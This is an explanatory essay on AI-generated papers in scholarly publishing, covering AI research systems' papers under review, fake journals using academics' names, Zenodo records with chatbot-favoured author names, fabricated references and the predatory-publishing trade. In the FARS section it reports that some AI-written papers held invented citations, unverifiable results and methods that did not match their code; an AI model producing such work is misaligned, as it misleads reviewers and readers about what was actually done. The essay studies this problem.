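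The workshop was easier to get into than the main conference. Lu and colleagues describe the bar at such workshops as "substantially lower but still non-trivial". This one, called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invited negative results, which would count against a paper at most venues. That must have helped a system that could run experiments competently but had not found an improvement.

Scientific American mentions two other AI systems that have had papers accepted. Zochi, with some human help, had a paper accepted at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, and a system from Autoscience succeeded at ICLR workshops. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told the magazine that the main conference's rules do not allow purely AI-written papers, so repeating the experiment openly there would now need an exemption. Sui admitted that conferences and journals usually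 have no reliable way to detect such papers.

### Larger tests in 2026

The 2026 tests cover many more papers, but the two largest did not use blind human review. In March and April, 55 volunteers reviewed 140 of the FARS papers, knowing that AI had written them. They used ICLR's scale from 0 to 10, where 6 is the threshold for acceptance. No reviewer gave an 8 or a 10. Sixteen papers (11%) averaged 6, but 14 of those had only one reviewer. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviewers, two averaged 6.

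Two in 95 is the better guide to how these papers would do at a conference, where several people read each submission. Even that rate may be too high, because reviewers were told not to mark papers down for being short, volunteers chose which papers to review, and two of the six people who wrote the FARS study are also listed as its reviewers. But some volunteers may have been harsher because they knew a machine had written the papers.

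The reviewers rated the papers' presentation higher than their soundness, and their contribution lowest. This is awkward for editors, who see presentation first when they screen a manuscript.

The volunteers could also compare each paper with its code, logs and raw data, and they reported integrity problems in 39 of the 140. They looked for problems such as invented citations, unverifiable results and methods that did not match the code. They reported such problems in 44% of the reviews that gave a 0 and 2% of those that gave a 6. So the built-in checks had not removed every problem, but most of the affected papers were weak enough to fail for other reasons.

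ScientistTwo has stronger results. Nam and colleagues gave it 107 research problems from recent papers at leading conferences, and it beat the best human-designed method on 86 of them. Two AI reviewing tools rated its papers 7.5 and 5.7 out of 10 on average. Both scores were above the same tools' averages for papers accepted at ICLR 2026 and at NeurIPS 2025, another major AI conference.

As Torres (2026) points out in *No. 027*, this is AI reviewing AI. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a conference, Agents4Science, that required AI authors and used AI reviewers. Tang and colleagues chose human reviewers for FARS because they thought automated ones seldom judge a paper's contribution well and are not built to detect fabrication. For ScientistTwo, the ratings matter less than the results. The team reran the code to confirm the reported numbers, and whether a method beats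 its rivals on a shared benchmark does not depend on a reviewer's opinion of the paper.

### Passing on merit

It is fair to say that the AI Scientist's paper passed peer review, but misleading to say the same of Diago's. The workshop's reviewers read a report of real experiments and may well have been right to approve it. Diago's paper had no experiment behind it, as any competent reader would have seen.

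Skuse's second paper falls between these two, with real computations but defective figures. Papers like this could take more of an editor's time than obvious nonsense, because someone has to read them closely to find what is wrong. Because manuscripts are confidential, reviewers for *IEEE Access* are not allowed to paste them into a public AI tool to write their reports, or to run them through a plagiarism checker or AI detector themselves. They have to report any suspicions to the journal.

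Someone can submit a competent paper without understanding it. In August 2026 Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, one of the editors-in-chief of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, picked ten papers that the journal was about to reject without review and asked their authors to talk with him. One withdrew the paper, one was too busy and one did not turn up. Shah asked the other seven about things like the problem they had studied, their notation and the results they claimed. Three of the seven could not answer even basic questions, according to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026). The journal rejected all ten papers.

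Shah chose from papers that were already in trouble, so the figure of three in seven can't be generalized to all submissions. An author who cannot explain a paper may also have bought it from a person instead of using AI. But the conversation tests whether authors can explain their papers, which a reference check cannot do, and it works just as well when every citation is real. Someone with a good AI-written paper could prepare for the conversation by studying the paper.

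## AI-written papers found in the published record

Diago knew his paper was fake because he had asked ChatGPT to write it. People looking for published AI-written papers must rely on clues, such as missing data, a detector's score or an author nobody can trace. With any of these clues, they will miss some fakes and wrongly suspect some honest work. But their searches can show whether papers like Diago's are published outside experiments.

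### The journal that used Spinellis's name

In December 2023 the *Global International Journal of Innovative Research* published "Global Business Strategies in the Digital Age" under the name of Diomidis Spinellis, who teaches software engineering at a university in Athens. He had neither written nor submitted it. Dominy (2026) reports in *Identity Theft in Academia* that Spinellis found out when a colleague asked him for a short piece about it for the department newsletter. The article had a valid DOI and a list of real, influential references that its text never cited.

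In *False authorship*, Spinellis (2025) describes downloading the journal's entire website in September 2024 to look for similar articles. Because the fake article lacked citations in its text, he used a program to count the brackets that might mark citations in each of the journal's 220 articles. He then read the 53 articles with the fewest brackets and ten of those with the most. He judged at least 48 of the 53 to be mostly AI-written because they were formulaic and lacked data, tables and figures. The other five showed signs of human work, and all ten articles with many brackets seemed to be written by people.

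He also ran ten of these articles through Turnitin, a service that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. The five from the first group scored between 82% and 100%, and the five from the second scored below 20%. These scores lend some support to his own reading, but ten articles is a small sample and detectors make mistakes. *Disclosure is not documentation*, a paper about recording the use of AI in research, cites studies suggesting that rewritten AI text can escape detection and that detectors can classify human scientific writing as AI-generated.

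Spinellis did not read the 157 articles in the middle of the ranking, where any AI-written article with plenty of citations would have ended up, so his count of 48 articles, or 22% of the journal, is a minimum. The rate of 48 in 53 is not an estimate for the whole journal, because he chose those 53 for looking suspicious. He could also have mistaken a vague article written by a person for one written by a chatbot.

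Other researchers have cited at least eight of the journal's articles and may have been misled by them. Conference proceedings from Springer Nature, a major publisher, cited one of the AI-written articles.

### What a journal gains when the author pays nothing

The journal charged $500 per article, but it is unlikely to have collected the fee for articles it attributed to professors without their knowledge. Two of these professors, Christodoulos Floudas and Georges Guiochon, had died several years before the articles under their names were published.

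Spinellis thinks the journal used these names to look respectable to paying authors, and the timing supports him. The first five articles in its first issue were fakes of this kind, and he found none after the 52nd of its 220 articles. A new journal needs published articles before anyone has a reason to submit, and AI can supply them cheaply. Spinellis got a 1,900-word article from ChatGPT with 67 words of instructions and a $20 subscription.

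At most 52 articles, less than a quarter of the total, can have appeared under borrowed names, though Dominy calls these the largest group in the journal. The rest, some of them apparently AI-written, seem to have carried the names of people who wanted a publication. Many of the authors were Indonesian, and 78 of the 220 contact addresses belonged to Indonesian universities. One author told Spinellis that the editors may attract customers by asking them to appear as the corresponding author on ready-made articles that the journal has already published. If so, the editors could sell authorship of the fake articles as well as use them to advertise the journal.

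In 2026 reporters found other journals that seemed to work similarly. Alan Said, a computer scientist at the University of Gothenburg, received a Google Scholar alert about a paper he had not written. Asaf (2026) investigated the journal and two others like it for Times Higher Education in *'AI slop' papers published under prominent academics' names*. The reprint in Inside Higher Ed (2026) reports that the three journals shared an editor in chief and board members. One had published dozens of papers under the names of prominent academics, including Fei-Fei Li and Christopher Manning of Stanford University.

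机器之心's *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者，Hinton、李飞飞、LeCun、吴恩达等中招* (2026) also includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, three of the best-known researchers in AI, among those falsely named as authors on AI-generated papers. Jure Leskovec of Stanford said he had not written or submitted the paper in his name, or known it existed. A researcher listed on the journal's editorial board said he had never heard of the journal.

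The evidence that someone misused these names is stronger than the evidence that AI wrote the papers. The case for AI authorship rests mainly on how the papers read. Said told Times Higher Education that the paper under his name looked AI-generated and had "no content".

All three journals had registered their web addresses in 2026 but displayed papers dated years earlier. Back issues make a journal look established, and AI can now produce years of them in a few days. Two of the journals charged $200 for a paper by five or more non-Indian authors. The third charged $80 for up to four authors and only $10 for five or more. At these prices, the journals would need to publish many papers to make much money.

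When Said complained to the company that had registered the journal's web address, it told him the article was gone, but the article was still online under someone else's name, and two days later it had a third author. Spinellis had a slightly better result. The journal in his case took down its whole website soon after he publicised the fake, then restored it without his article but with the others.

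Said worries that a new PhD student might see his name and think the journal is a safe place to submit. 机器之心 reports that when someone on X asked why anyone would do this, Manning pointed to the same motive and added that it might even work. The evidence for that motive is circumstantial: the advertised fees and the timing at Spinellis's journal, rather than testimony from anyone who ran a journal or paid one. Still, the motive explains why a journal would attribute a paper to someone who did not ask for it, and it is hard to think of anyone else who would benefit.

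Putting a famous person's name on a paper can also draw unwanted attention to it. In April 2026 the cardiologist Eric Topol discovered a paper under his name in the *Journal of Digital Health Implementation*. He has more than a million followers on social media, and the paper, journal and publisher all disappeared within hours of his warning, according to Dominy. The journal had listed real academics as editors without their knowledge. One of them, Zarnie Khadjesari of the University of East Anglia, had to defend herself publicly against suspicion that she had taken part.

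NBC News' *Academic journals publishing fake AI generated stories* (2026) reported in May that another network of journals had published more than a hundred AI-generated papers in recent months, "in some cases" under the names of professors at top universities. One was Vasant Dhar, who teaches data science at New York University. He heard about his supposed paper from a colleague, and it had also appeared on his Google Scholar profile.

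### 1,655 records and Elena Vasquez

*The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports 1,655 Zenodo records credited to apparently invented authors. Zenodo is a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, and anyone with a free account can upload a paper there and get a DOI.

Brzozowski and Chung, who work at Samsung's AI centre in Warsaw, had earlier come across papers from a *Journal of Functional Materials* and a *Journal of Computer Engineering*. Neither title had a record at Crossref or a publisher. They searched Zenodo for both titles and got 1,661 results, six of which were genuine papers from a real journal with a similar name. The other records had publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but DataCite, which registers Zenodo's DOIs, had logged 99% of them in March and April 2026. Uploaders can enter any publication date but cannot change the registration date. About 25 records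 were uploaded a day for two months, almost certainly by a program.

This is strong evidence that the publication details are false, but weaker evidence that AI wrote the papers, because Brzozowski and Chung identified the records by their journals, dates and DOIs, which don't show who wrote the text. The search also missed any fake paper attributed to a different journal, so the 1,655 records don't show how many fakes Zenodo holds.

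The most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers, less than 5% of the records. Brzozowski and Chung had already shown that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, favours this name when asked to invent an expert. Liam Chen came next with 74 papers, and eight Italian-sounding names appeared exactly 17 times each, as if a program had been working through a list. None of these other names had been a favourite in Brzozowski and Chung's tests of AI models.

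Brzozowski and Chung found the Zenodo records by searching for journal titles, although Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, introduces the finding by saying that Brzozowski could search databases of papers for names that models often generate. Searching by journal title makes the result more convincing, because Vasquez was the most common name even though they hadn't searched for it.

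Brzozowski and Chung searched ResearchGate, a networking site where researchers post papers, for names that chatbots favour and found 436 records. This search misses fakes under other names and can include real people, since some researchers certainly are called Marcus Chen. As a check, they also counted pages with surnames that chatbots do not favour, such as Ramirez and Liu. There were between two and 11 of these a month from 2024 to 2026, while the number of pages with the favoured surnames rose sharply in December 2025 and reached 62 in April 2026.

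One ResearchGate paper about linking farmers to markets listed Elena Vasquez and Aris Thorne as co-authors. Google's Gemini often generates the name Thorne. Whoever produced the paper may have used more than one chatbot, or copied names from other fakes.

As of May 2026, Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the 1,655 Zenodo records, and Brzozowski and Chung found no sign that real papers were citing them. The records could still spread, because any database that collects DataCite's records can add them, much as OpenAlex added Diago's paper.

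Nobody has identified the uploader. Both fake journals have websites and issue their own DOIs, but the DOIs don't work. Brzozowski and Chung infer that someone used Zenodo to get working ones.

### Why chatbots keep choosing the same names

A language model writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word, or piece of a word, given the text so far. The question of who discovered penicillin has one good answer, but thousands of names would suit a fictional marine biologist, so the model tends to use whichever name its training made most likely. It normally has no record of the names it used in other conversations, so it can give thousands of people the same one.

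Brzozowski and Chung measured this by giving models 30 different requests, each for one fictional expert. A version of Claude from May 2025 named Elena Vasquez about two-thirds of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash named Aris Thorne 93% of the time. Some names also appeared together. When the researchers asked the same version of Claude for two experts, 23% of the answers included both Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen.

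It is less clear why these particular names appear so often. An earlier analysis that Brzozowski and Chung cite found "Dr. Thorne" 204 times in 26 book descriptions from a science fiction dataset, so some names may be overrepresented in the training text. Others attribute the pattern to the later stage of training, in which developers reward the answers people prefer. Brzozowski and Chung did not test either explanation.

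Vasquez appears much less often in text from newer versions of Claude, and in only 6% and 10% of answers from two of the most recent versions tested. Brzozowski told Maiberg that the names may also become less reliable for showing which model wrote a text, because they are now all over the web and get into every developer's training data.

These names are almost the opposite of Diago's. He chose Sneakydez, Cheatillo and "Me-Lo, I." so that anyone who glanced at the references would see the joke. The name Elena Vasquez looks ordinary on a single paper, and becomes suspicious only when someone compares many papers and finds it on 77 from journals that do not exist. An editor with one submission would have to look up the author to discover that she is invented, and should do so before assuming anything, because a real Elena Vasquez may one day submit a paper.

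### Agricola's estimate for mathematics

These searches cannot show what share of all published papers is AI-written, because they began with journals or names already under suspicion. Ilka Agricola, a mathematician at the University of Marburg, estimates that worthless papers in predatory journals now outnumber serious papers in mathematics.

The estimate covers bad papers written by people as well as by AI. A proper count would require a complete list of predatory journals, which does not exist, and a way to decide which of their papers are worthless. Stings cannot identify the worthless papers, because a journal that accepts nonsense may also publish competent work, as the obstetrics journal seems to have done. Agricola's figure is best treated as an informed opinion about the size of the problem.

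### Fabricated references in established journals

The problems found in established journals are usually smaller, since these journals have real editors and a reputation to lose. A typical case is a paper by real authors citing a source that doesn't exist.

Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (November 2026) reported that Taylor & Francis had retracted an opinion piece by the editors of its *Journal of Further and Higher Education*. The piece, published in May and about attacks on academic freedom, was retracted because it contained several fake references and the editors could not explain how they got there. The case is embarrassing because editors are supposed to catch such references in other people's papers.

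*Five articles with fake references found in the British Educational Research Journal* lists the references that Vainker apparently could not match to any real work. He considers the journal one of the leading ones in British education research and fears that AI-written papers are pushing out competent ones. The five articles show that the journal was not checking every reference, but they don't establish how common fake references are in it.

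Corrections can be slow even when the error is easy to confirm. In November 2025 the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences*, a Springer Nature title, published a paper citing a nonexistent *Nature* article attributed to a cofounder of Retraction Watch. A year later the journal had still not updated the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026). Most researchers would have much less leverage than the cofounder, who runs a well-known website about errors in journals.

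Some editors take more trouble. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that the editor in chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed the scholar Sarah Richardson in March 2026 about an invented citation involving her work.

A fabricated reference shows that the authors did not check it, but not that AI wrote the whole paper or that the research is fake. Topaz nearly published a fabricated reference himself after using a chatbot to polish a commentary. Automated systems such as Google's ScientistTwo can also write papers with clean reference lists, so the absence of fabricated references does not show that a person wrote the paper.

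### Leftover text and favourite phrases

A paper's wording can also suggest AI use. A researcher named Farhang was shocked to find herself listed as an author of a paper without her consent. Retraction Watch reported in *Researcher ‘honestly shocked’ to discover name on paper, editor claims misunderstanding* that at least two of the paper's references still contained placeholders, "insert pages" and "conference or journal name". Chatbots often leave blanks like these for the user to fill in, though a person working from a template could leave them too. A careful editor would have noticed them either way. The journal removed the paper from its site, but Farhang said it was still on ResearchGate and a university website.

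Swedish researchers identified more than 100 suspected AI-written articles on Google Scholar, according to The Epoch Times' *How AI Is Supercharging Scientific Fraud*. They worried that people could use such articles for "evidence hacking", their term for planting research to manipulate public debate. But Google Scholar covers so many kinds of journals that readers can infer little from the total about the established ones.

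Searching for obvious chatbot leftovers identifies only careless authors. Vainker also searched for phrases that a reader would probably not notice. Times Higher Education's *Tackle ‘AI slop’ in education research ‘or lose teacher trust’* gives some of his counts.

| Phrase | Before 2023 | Since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "This approach allows for a more nuanced understanding of" | 54 | 791 |
| "underscoring the need for a nuanced" | 17 | 583 |
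| "tailored to diverse cultural contexts" | 6 | 94 |

The number of published papers has grown far less than 15-fold or 34-fold since 2023, and the earlier column covers far more years, so chatbots are the obvious explanation for most of the increase. But the counts do not show which papers are AI-written, since people used all three phrases before ChatGPT existed. They also miss authors who edit the phrases out, and newer models may use the phrases at different rates.

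A phrase also can't show what the author used the chatbot for. Vainker said that most of the papers he suspected of undeclared AI use had authors from China. Times Higher Education asked him whether those authors might be using AI to make their English more readable rather than to commit fraud. A researcher who ran a real study and had ChatGPT tidy the prose would produce the same phrases as someone who invented the study, so telling them apart requires the data or a conversation with the author.

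Vainker wants a full review of peer review and editing at the British Educational Research Association's journals. The association could start by looking up every reference before sending a paper to reviewers, which would probably have stopped the five articles on his list.

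## How large the trade is and why researchers pay

Agricola's estimate covers papers in one subject. For the whole trade, journals are easiest to count. According to the extract in Briefly, El País reported in its February 2026 article on Diago that Cabells's list of predatory journals had passed 20,000, up from 15,000 five years earlier and 10,000 seven years earlier. The newspaper called this a growing business, but on these figures the list's growth slowed from about 2,500 journals a year to about 1,000. Fewer predatory journals may be opening, or Cabells may have started with a backlog of journals to examine and worked through it.

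The number of journals is also a poor guide to how many papers they publish or how much they earn, since one title may publish thousands of articles and another none. Shen and Björk tried to estimate journfals, papers and income for 2014 by sampling journals from Beall's list. They estimated that about 8,000 of nearly 12,000 titles were active, and that these published 420,000 papers that year at an average fee of $178. If every author had paid, the income would have been about $75 million. At the $2,949 that the obstetrics journal asked Diago to pay, it would have been more than $1.2 billion, so an estimate based on one journal's asking price could be far off.

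Repeating this with Cabells's list would take a lot of work. *Distinguishing articles in questionable and non-questionable journals using quantitative indicators* (2024) used the list to find questionable psychology journals because it was current and gave reasons for its entries, but the search was largely manual. To shorten it, the study first excluded every journal in the DOAJ or Web of Science as unlikely to be questionable. This was sensible, but it probably removed some journals that don't review properly, since publishers in the DOAJ accepted Bohannon's fake cancer paper in 45% of their decisions.

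### Journals flagged by software

Software can examine journals faster than people can. In 2025 Zhuang, Acuña and a colleague published a classifier in *Science Advances*. This program learned to sort journals from the DOAJ's decisions about which ones met its standards, using each journal's website and data on its articles. The questionable journals tended to publish unusually many articles and to have authors who listed more affiliations and cited themselves more.

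The team ran the classifier on about 15,000 open-access journals, and it flagged more than 1,400. After people checked a sample, the team estimated that about 350 of the flagged journals, or a quarter, were probably legitimate. That leaves just over 1,000, or 7% of those tested. This is consistent with Cabells's 20,000, because the team tested a limited set of journals and the classifier misses some bad ones.

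A one-in-four chance that a flag is wrong is serious for an honest journal, and the proportion of wrong flags can be much higher when most of the journals tested are good. *Unveiling the Predators* (2026), a review of methods for spotting predatory journals, describes a test of another classifier on the *Financial Times* list of 50 leading business journals. The classifier labelled 44 as suspected predatory and only six as normal, so nearly all 44 flags were presumably false.

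These programs also repeat mistakes in the lists they are trained on. One tool in the review was trained on 833 journals from an updated version of Beall's list and a similar blacklist, and on 1,213 that the DOAJ and a Berlin health institute considered legitimate. If the blacklists wrongly included poor but honest journals, the tool may wrongly flag others like them, so a flag is a good reason for a person to look at a journal but not enough to condemn it.

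### Suspected fake papers

Richardson, Hong and colleagues, at Northwestern University and elsewhere, counted papers instead. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (2025) examines paper mills, businesses that produce fake or worthless papers and sell authorship of them. The researchers combined several collections of suspected paper-mill articles compiled by experts, who had looked for unexpected similarities between articles and for "tortured phrases", the odd wording that results when software replaces standard technical terms with synonyms to hide copying.

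The combined collection contained 32,786 articles, and the number published each year had been doubling every 1.5 years. The total number of scientific papers doubles about every 15 years. The number of retracted papers doubled every 3.3 years, so retractions were falling further behind.

The fast growth started from a small base. The whole collection covers many years, but it is less than 0.6% of the size of OpenAlex's list for 2020 alone, which has about 5.6 million articles. Richardson and colleagues report that experts think most paper-mill articles have escaped detection. They also acknowledge that the trend could partly reflect people looking harder for fakes. Searching for tortured phrases may miss many of the newer fakes, because an author who uses ChatGPT doesn't need synonym software.

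Some of these papers appear in journals that are not predatory. The team also examined 2,213 articles that shared images, so at least some of the experiments did not happen as described. Springer Nature had published 16% of them, Wiley 11% and Elsevier 10%. A few editors can help paper mills get into such journals. At *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that names the editor who handled each paper, the team identified 45 editors with suspicious patterns, such as accepting far more papers that were later retracted than chance would explain. These editors had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30% of its retracted ones, and 25 of them had also written papers that the journal retracted.

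### What OMICS earned

Predatory publishers don't usually publish their accounts, but a lawsuit revealed one company's income. In August 2016 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers in the United States, sued OMICS, a publisher in Hyderabad, India, that claimed to run more than 700 journals. It also sued two related companies and their owner, Srinubabu Gedela. In *Federal Trade Commission v. OMICS Group Inc* (2019), the US District Court for the District of Nevada found that the defendants had deceived authors about peer review, editors, fees and the standing of their journals. It ordered them to repay $50,130,811.

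The FTC calculated this sum from OMICS's records. According to the *Brief of the Federal Trade Commission* (2019), the companies took in $50,740,100 between August 2011 and July 2017 and returned $609,289 in refunds and reversed card payments. The remainder is about $8.5 million a year, a ninth of the $75 million that Shen and Björk's figures imply for the whole trade in 2014.

That comparison is rough because the OMICS total includes fees for scientific conferences, which could cost more than $1,000 a person. OMICS gave the FTC a list of almost 69,000 published articles. Even if all the money had come from those articles, the average would have been only about $730 per article. Five authors who gave statements had received bills between $919 and $2,719. Many others presumably got discounts or, like Diago, never paid.

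The court records also show that OMICS had a record of some kind of review for only 49% of its articles. For 166 of its journals, it had no evidence that anyone had reviewed a single article. It advertised 50,000 expert editors and reviewers but could name only 14,598 and prove that only 380 had agreed to serve. Some editors said they had never received a manuscript.

The evidence included hoaxes. Two OMICS journals had accepted Bohannon's flawed papers without substantive comments. In 2016 another published an article by Spears, a journalist at the *Ottawa Citizen*, that mixed text from Aristotle with unrelated modern words and invented ones. Either hoax alone would have had the same limits as Diago's, but the company's own records showed that the problem went far beyond a few papers.

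The court decided the case without a trial because OMICS offered almost nothing to contradict the evidence, relying mainly on statements from Gedela, from a lawyer and from one satisfied author, Cindy Orser. Even so, many of the court's findings rested on what OMICS had produced or admitted. For example, it conceded that none of its journals was in Medline, the selective medical index whose logo it had put on its websites.

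### Enforcement after the judgment

OMICS can still publish unreviewed papers under the court's order, but it must tell authors if independent experts will not review their work. It must also clearly disclose every fee, including any charge for withdrawing a paper. These requirements address the deception, but authors who want an unreviewed publication can still buy one.

OMICS appealed, but in *Federal Trade Commission v. OMICS Group Inc* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the whole judgment. Judge Hunsaker agreed that fraud pervaded the journals but thought the sum was too high. The FTC's expert had found false claims about organisers or speakers in 60 of 100 conference advertisements, so Hunsaker saw no reason to treat the income from all the conferences as dishonest.

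Seven months later the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the section of the law the FTC had used does not let courts order repayment, according to SCOTUSblog's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). OMICS had not made that argument in its appeal, so the Ninth Circuit treated it as forfeited. The FTC can still ask a court to stop a deceptive publisher, but getting authors' money back now usually requires a slower procedure.

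It is unclear whether OMICS ever paid. BioSpace's *$50 Million Judgment Against Omics Underlines Problem With Predatory Scientific Publishers* raised this doubt at the time, because the company was in India and the judgment was American. Gedela had also filed papers to dissolve the American companies in mid-2017, before the case was decided. In September 2017, a preliminary order required OMICS to stop deceiving authors, but the company kept sending invitations that didn't mention fees. In October 2019, after the final order, the FTC wrote that many of the practices were continuing.

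### Deceived authors and willing buyers

The authors who complained about OMICS had clearly been deceived. Many learned of the fee only when the bill arrived after acceptance. When they tried to withdraw their papers, OMICS often ignored them or demanded another fee. OMICS said one author, Katz, owed more than $2,000, and sent him so many demands that he feared for his credit rating.

But people who are happy with what they bought don't complain to a consumer agency. OMICS argued that authors who submitted another paper could not have been confused. The court replied that OMICS had not shown how many such authors there were, and that false claims about editors and indexing could deceive the same person twice. This settled the legal question, because the FTC did not have to prove that each author had been misled. The $50.1 million therefore can't be used to estimate how much of the money came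 from people who were deceived.

*Lucha Contra las Revistas y los Congresos Académicos Depredadores* (2022) summarises a study by the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of science academies, that surveyed more than 1,800 researchers around the world. About 14% said they had published in a predatory journal or taken part in a predatory conference, in many cases without realising it. This figure could be too low, because few people will readily admit to buying a publication and those who are still deceived will answer no. It could also be too high if researchers who knew they had been deceived were more willing to respond.

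A survey of medical residents at large hospitals in southwest China, which Richardson and colleagues cite, asked about misconduct, which is more deliberate than answering a misleading email. In 2022 and 2023, 46.7% of respondents admitted to buying or selling papers, having someone else write their papers, or writing papers for others. The question combined several practices, so the share who had bought a paper was probably smaller. One group of doctors in one region also can't represent researchers everywhere.

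Some businesses serve such customers openly. Richardson and colleagues followed one called ARDA, which offers help with writing papers and lists journals in which it guarantees publication. No journal with real peer review could honestly give that guarantee, so customers have good reason to suspect that their papers won't be properly reviewed. Diago's paper on teaching mathematics to pregnant women would have fit in these journals, which published articles outside their subjects. A journal on HIV/AIDS care, for example, published one about roasting hazelnuts. In the five journals that the team examined closely, between 34% and 98.7% of the articles were off-topic.

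Many authors probably fall between the victims and the buyers. An author may suspect that a journal's review is weak but submit anyway because a deadline is close. Journals vary in the same way, and *Never mind predatory publishers… what about ‘grey’ publishers?* (Nicholas, Herman and colleagues, 2023) draws attention to publishers that are neither plainly fraudulent nor fully trusted. An author who picks one of these may have deliberately weighed speed and reputation.

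### Promotion rules in Spain

Researchers pay to publish because publications affect their careers. In Spain, academics can request an assessment of their research for each six-year period, usually by submitting five pieces of work. A successful assessment brings extra pay and helps with promotion. Diago told Elhuyar that he had passed one assessment for his astrophysics and a second for his work on mathematics teaching, and that he would apply for a third the following year.

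Diago thought the pressure to publish had become dangerous because it encourages unethical behaviour. He had trouble getting a permanent post himself, and he also objected that the pressure was unfair to researchers who had recently become mothers or were caring for relatives, since they fall behind while doing other important work. Richardson and colleagues cite research that links misconduct to a sense of injustice and to a lack of opportunity and training. Diago's grievance fits that pattern, but he responded with a hoax paper that he could not use for promotion.

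Segarra-Saavedra and colleagues, who sent a shuffled article to journals that had emailed Spanish academics, write that some publishers exploit the growing demands of accreditation and promotion in Spain. *Detectando patrones anómalos de publicación científica en España (II). Las causas* (2024) notes that researchers have warned since the 1990s that Spanish evaluation changes how scientists publish. It is therefore plausible that the evaluation rules encourage the trade, but neither work establishes how many Spanish authors knowingly pay to publish without review.

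The six-year assessment should give researchers little reason to pay predatory journals, because a paper in a journal that assessors distrust is unlikely to be among a researcher's best five. El País reported that no serious institution takes predatory journals into account. Less careful committees may still count papers in them, and paying to publish a bad paper can be worthwhile where a rule rewards the number of papers.

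Spain's national evaluation agency, ANECA, has tried to deal with the problem, at first clumsily. In 2021 it published a report listing journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, that would not count in evaluations, according to Stegmann in the newspaper *ABC*. The publisher MDPI accused the report of lacking academic rigour. Whatever ANECA intended, a list that casts doubt on such reputable journals does little to help researchers avoid fraudulent ones.

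In 2023 ANECA signed international agreements against judging papers by the journal they appear in. Its new criteria for the six-year periods, issued that December, give more weight to each work's content and contribution. This is a sensible response to authors who buy publications, since a purchased paper is harder to defend when its author has to explain why it matters. But assessors have to read the explanations carefully, and it is too early to credit the change with any reduction in predatory publishing.

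### What reduces the trade

A journal that is removed from a selective index becomes less attractive to buyers, because many universities give credit only for articles in indexed journals. Richardson and colleagues found that Scopus, a selective index run by Elsevier, later removed 13 (33%) of the 39 indexed journals that ARDA was offering in 2020, compared with 0.5% of all active journals in Scopus.

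In May 2021, ARDA dropped a group of journals that Scopus had removed and soon replaced them with others. Its list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Removal therefore hurt individual journals but did not stop ARDA, the company that sold places in them. Scopus and Web of Science each remove about a hundred journals a year, but roughly ten times as many journals publish suspected paper-mill articles.

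Retraction has been slow too. By the time of the study, journals had retracted only 34% of the 2,213 articles with shared images. Even a quick retraction might not deter every buyer, since the paper may already have earned its author a promotion.

ARDA's behaviour also suggests that changing the incentives could work, but only if the new rule is hard to get round. When universities required indexed journals, buyers did not have to write better papers, because ARDA could offer places in journals that were still indexed. It listed 17 journals that Richardson and colleagues suspect were "hijacked", meaning that a paper mill had taken over a once-legitimate journal. A committee that read a few of each candidate's papers would be harder to satisfy than one that checked a database, though reading takes time and committees can be unfair in other ways.

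The evidence that warning authors works is weaker. Diago remarked that training courses already teach researchers about predatory journals, yet Cabells's list has kept growing. The list might have grown faster without the warnings, so its growth doesn't prove they are useless. A fair test would be to train some researchers and not others, then compare where both groups published over the following years. Warnings could still help people like the OMICS authors who didn't know about the fees, but they will do little to discourage ARDA's customers, who chose the company because it guaranteed publication.
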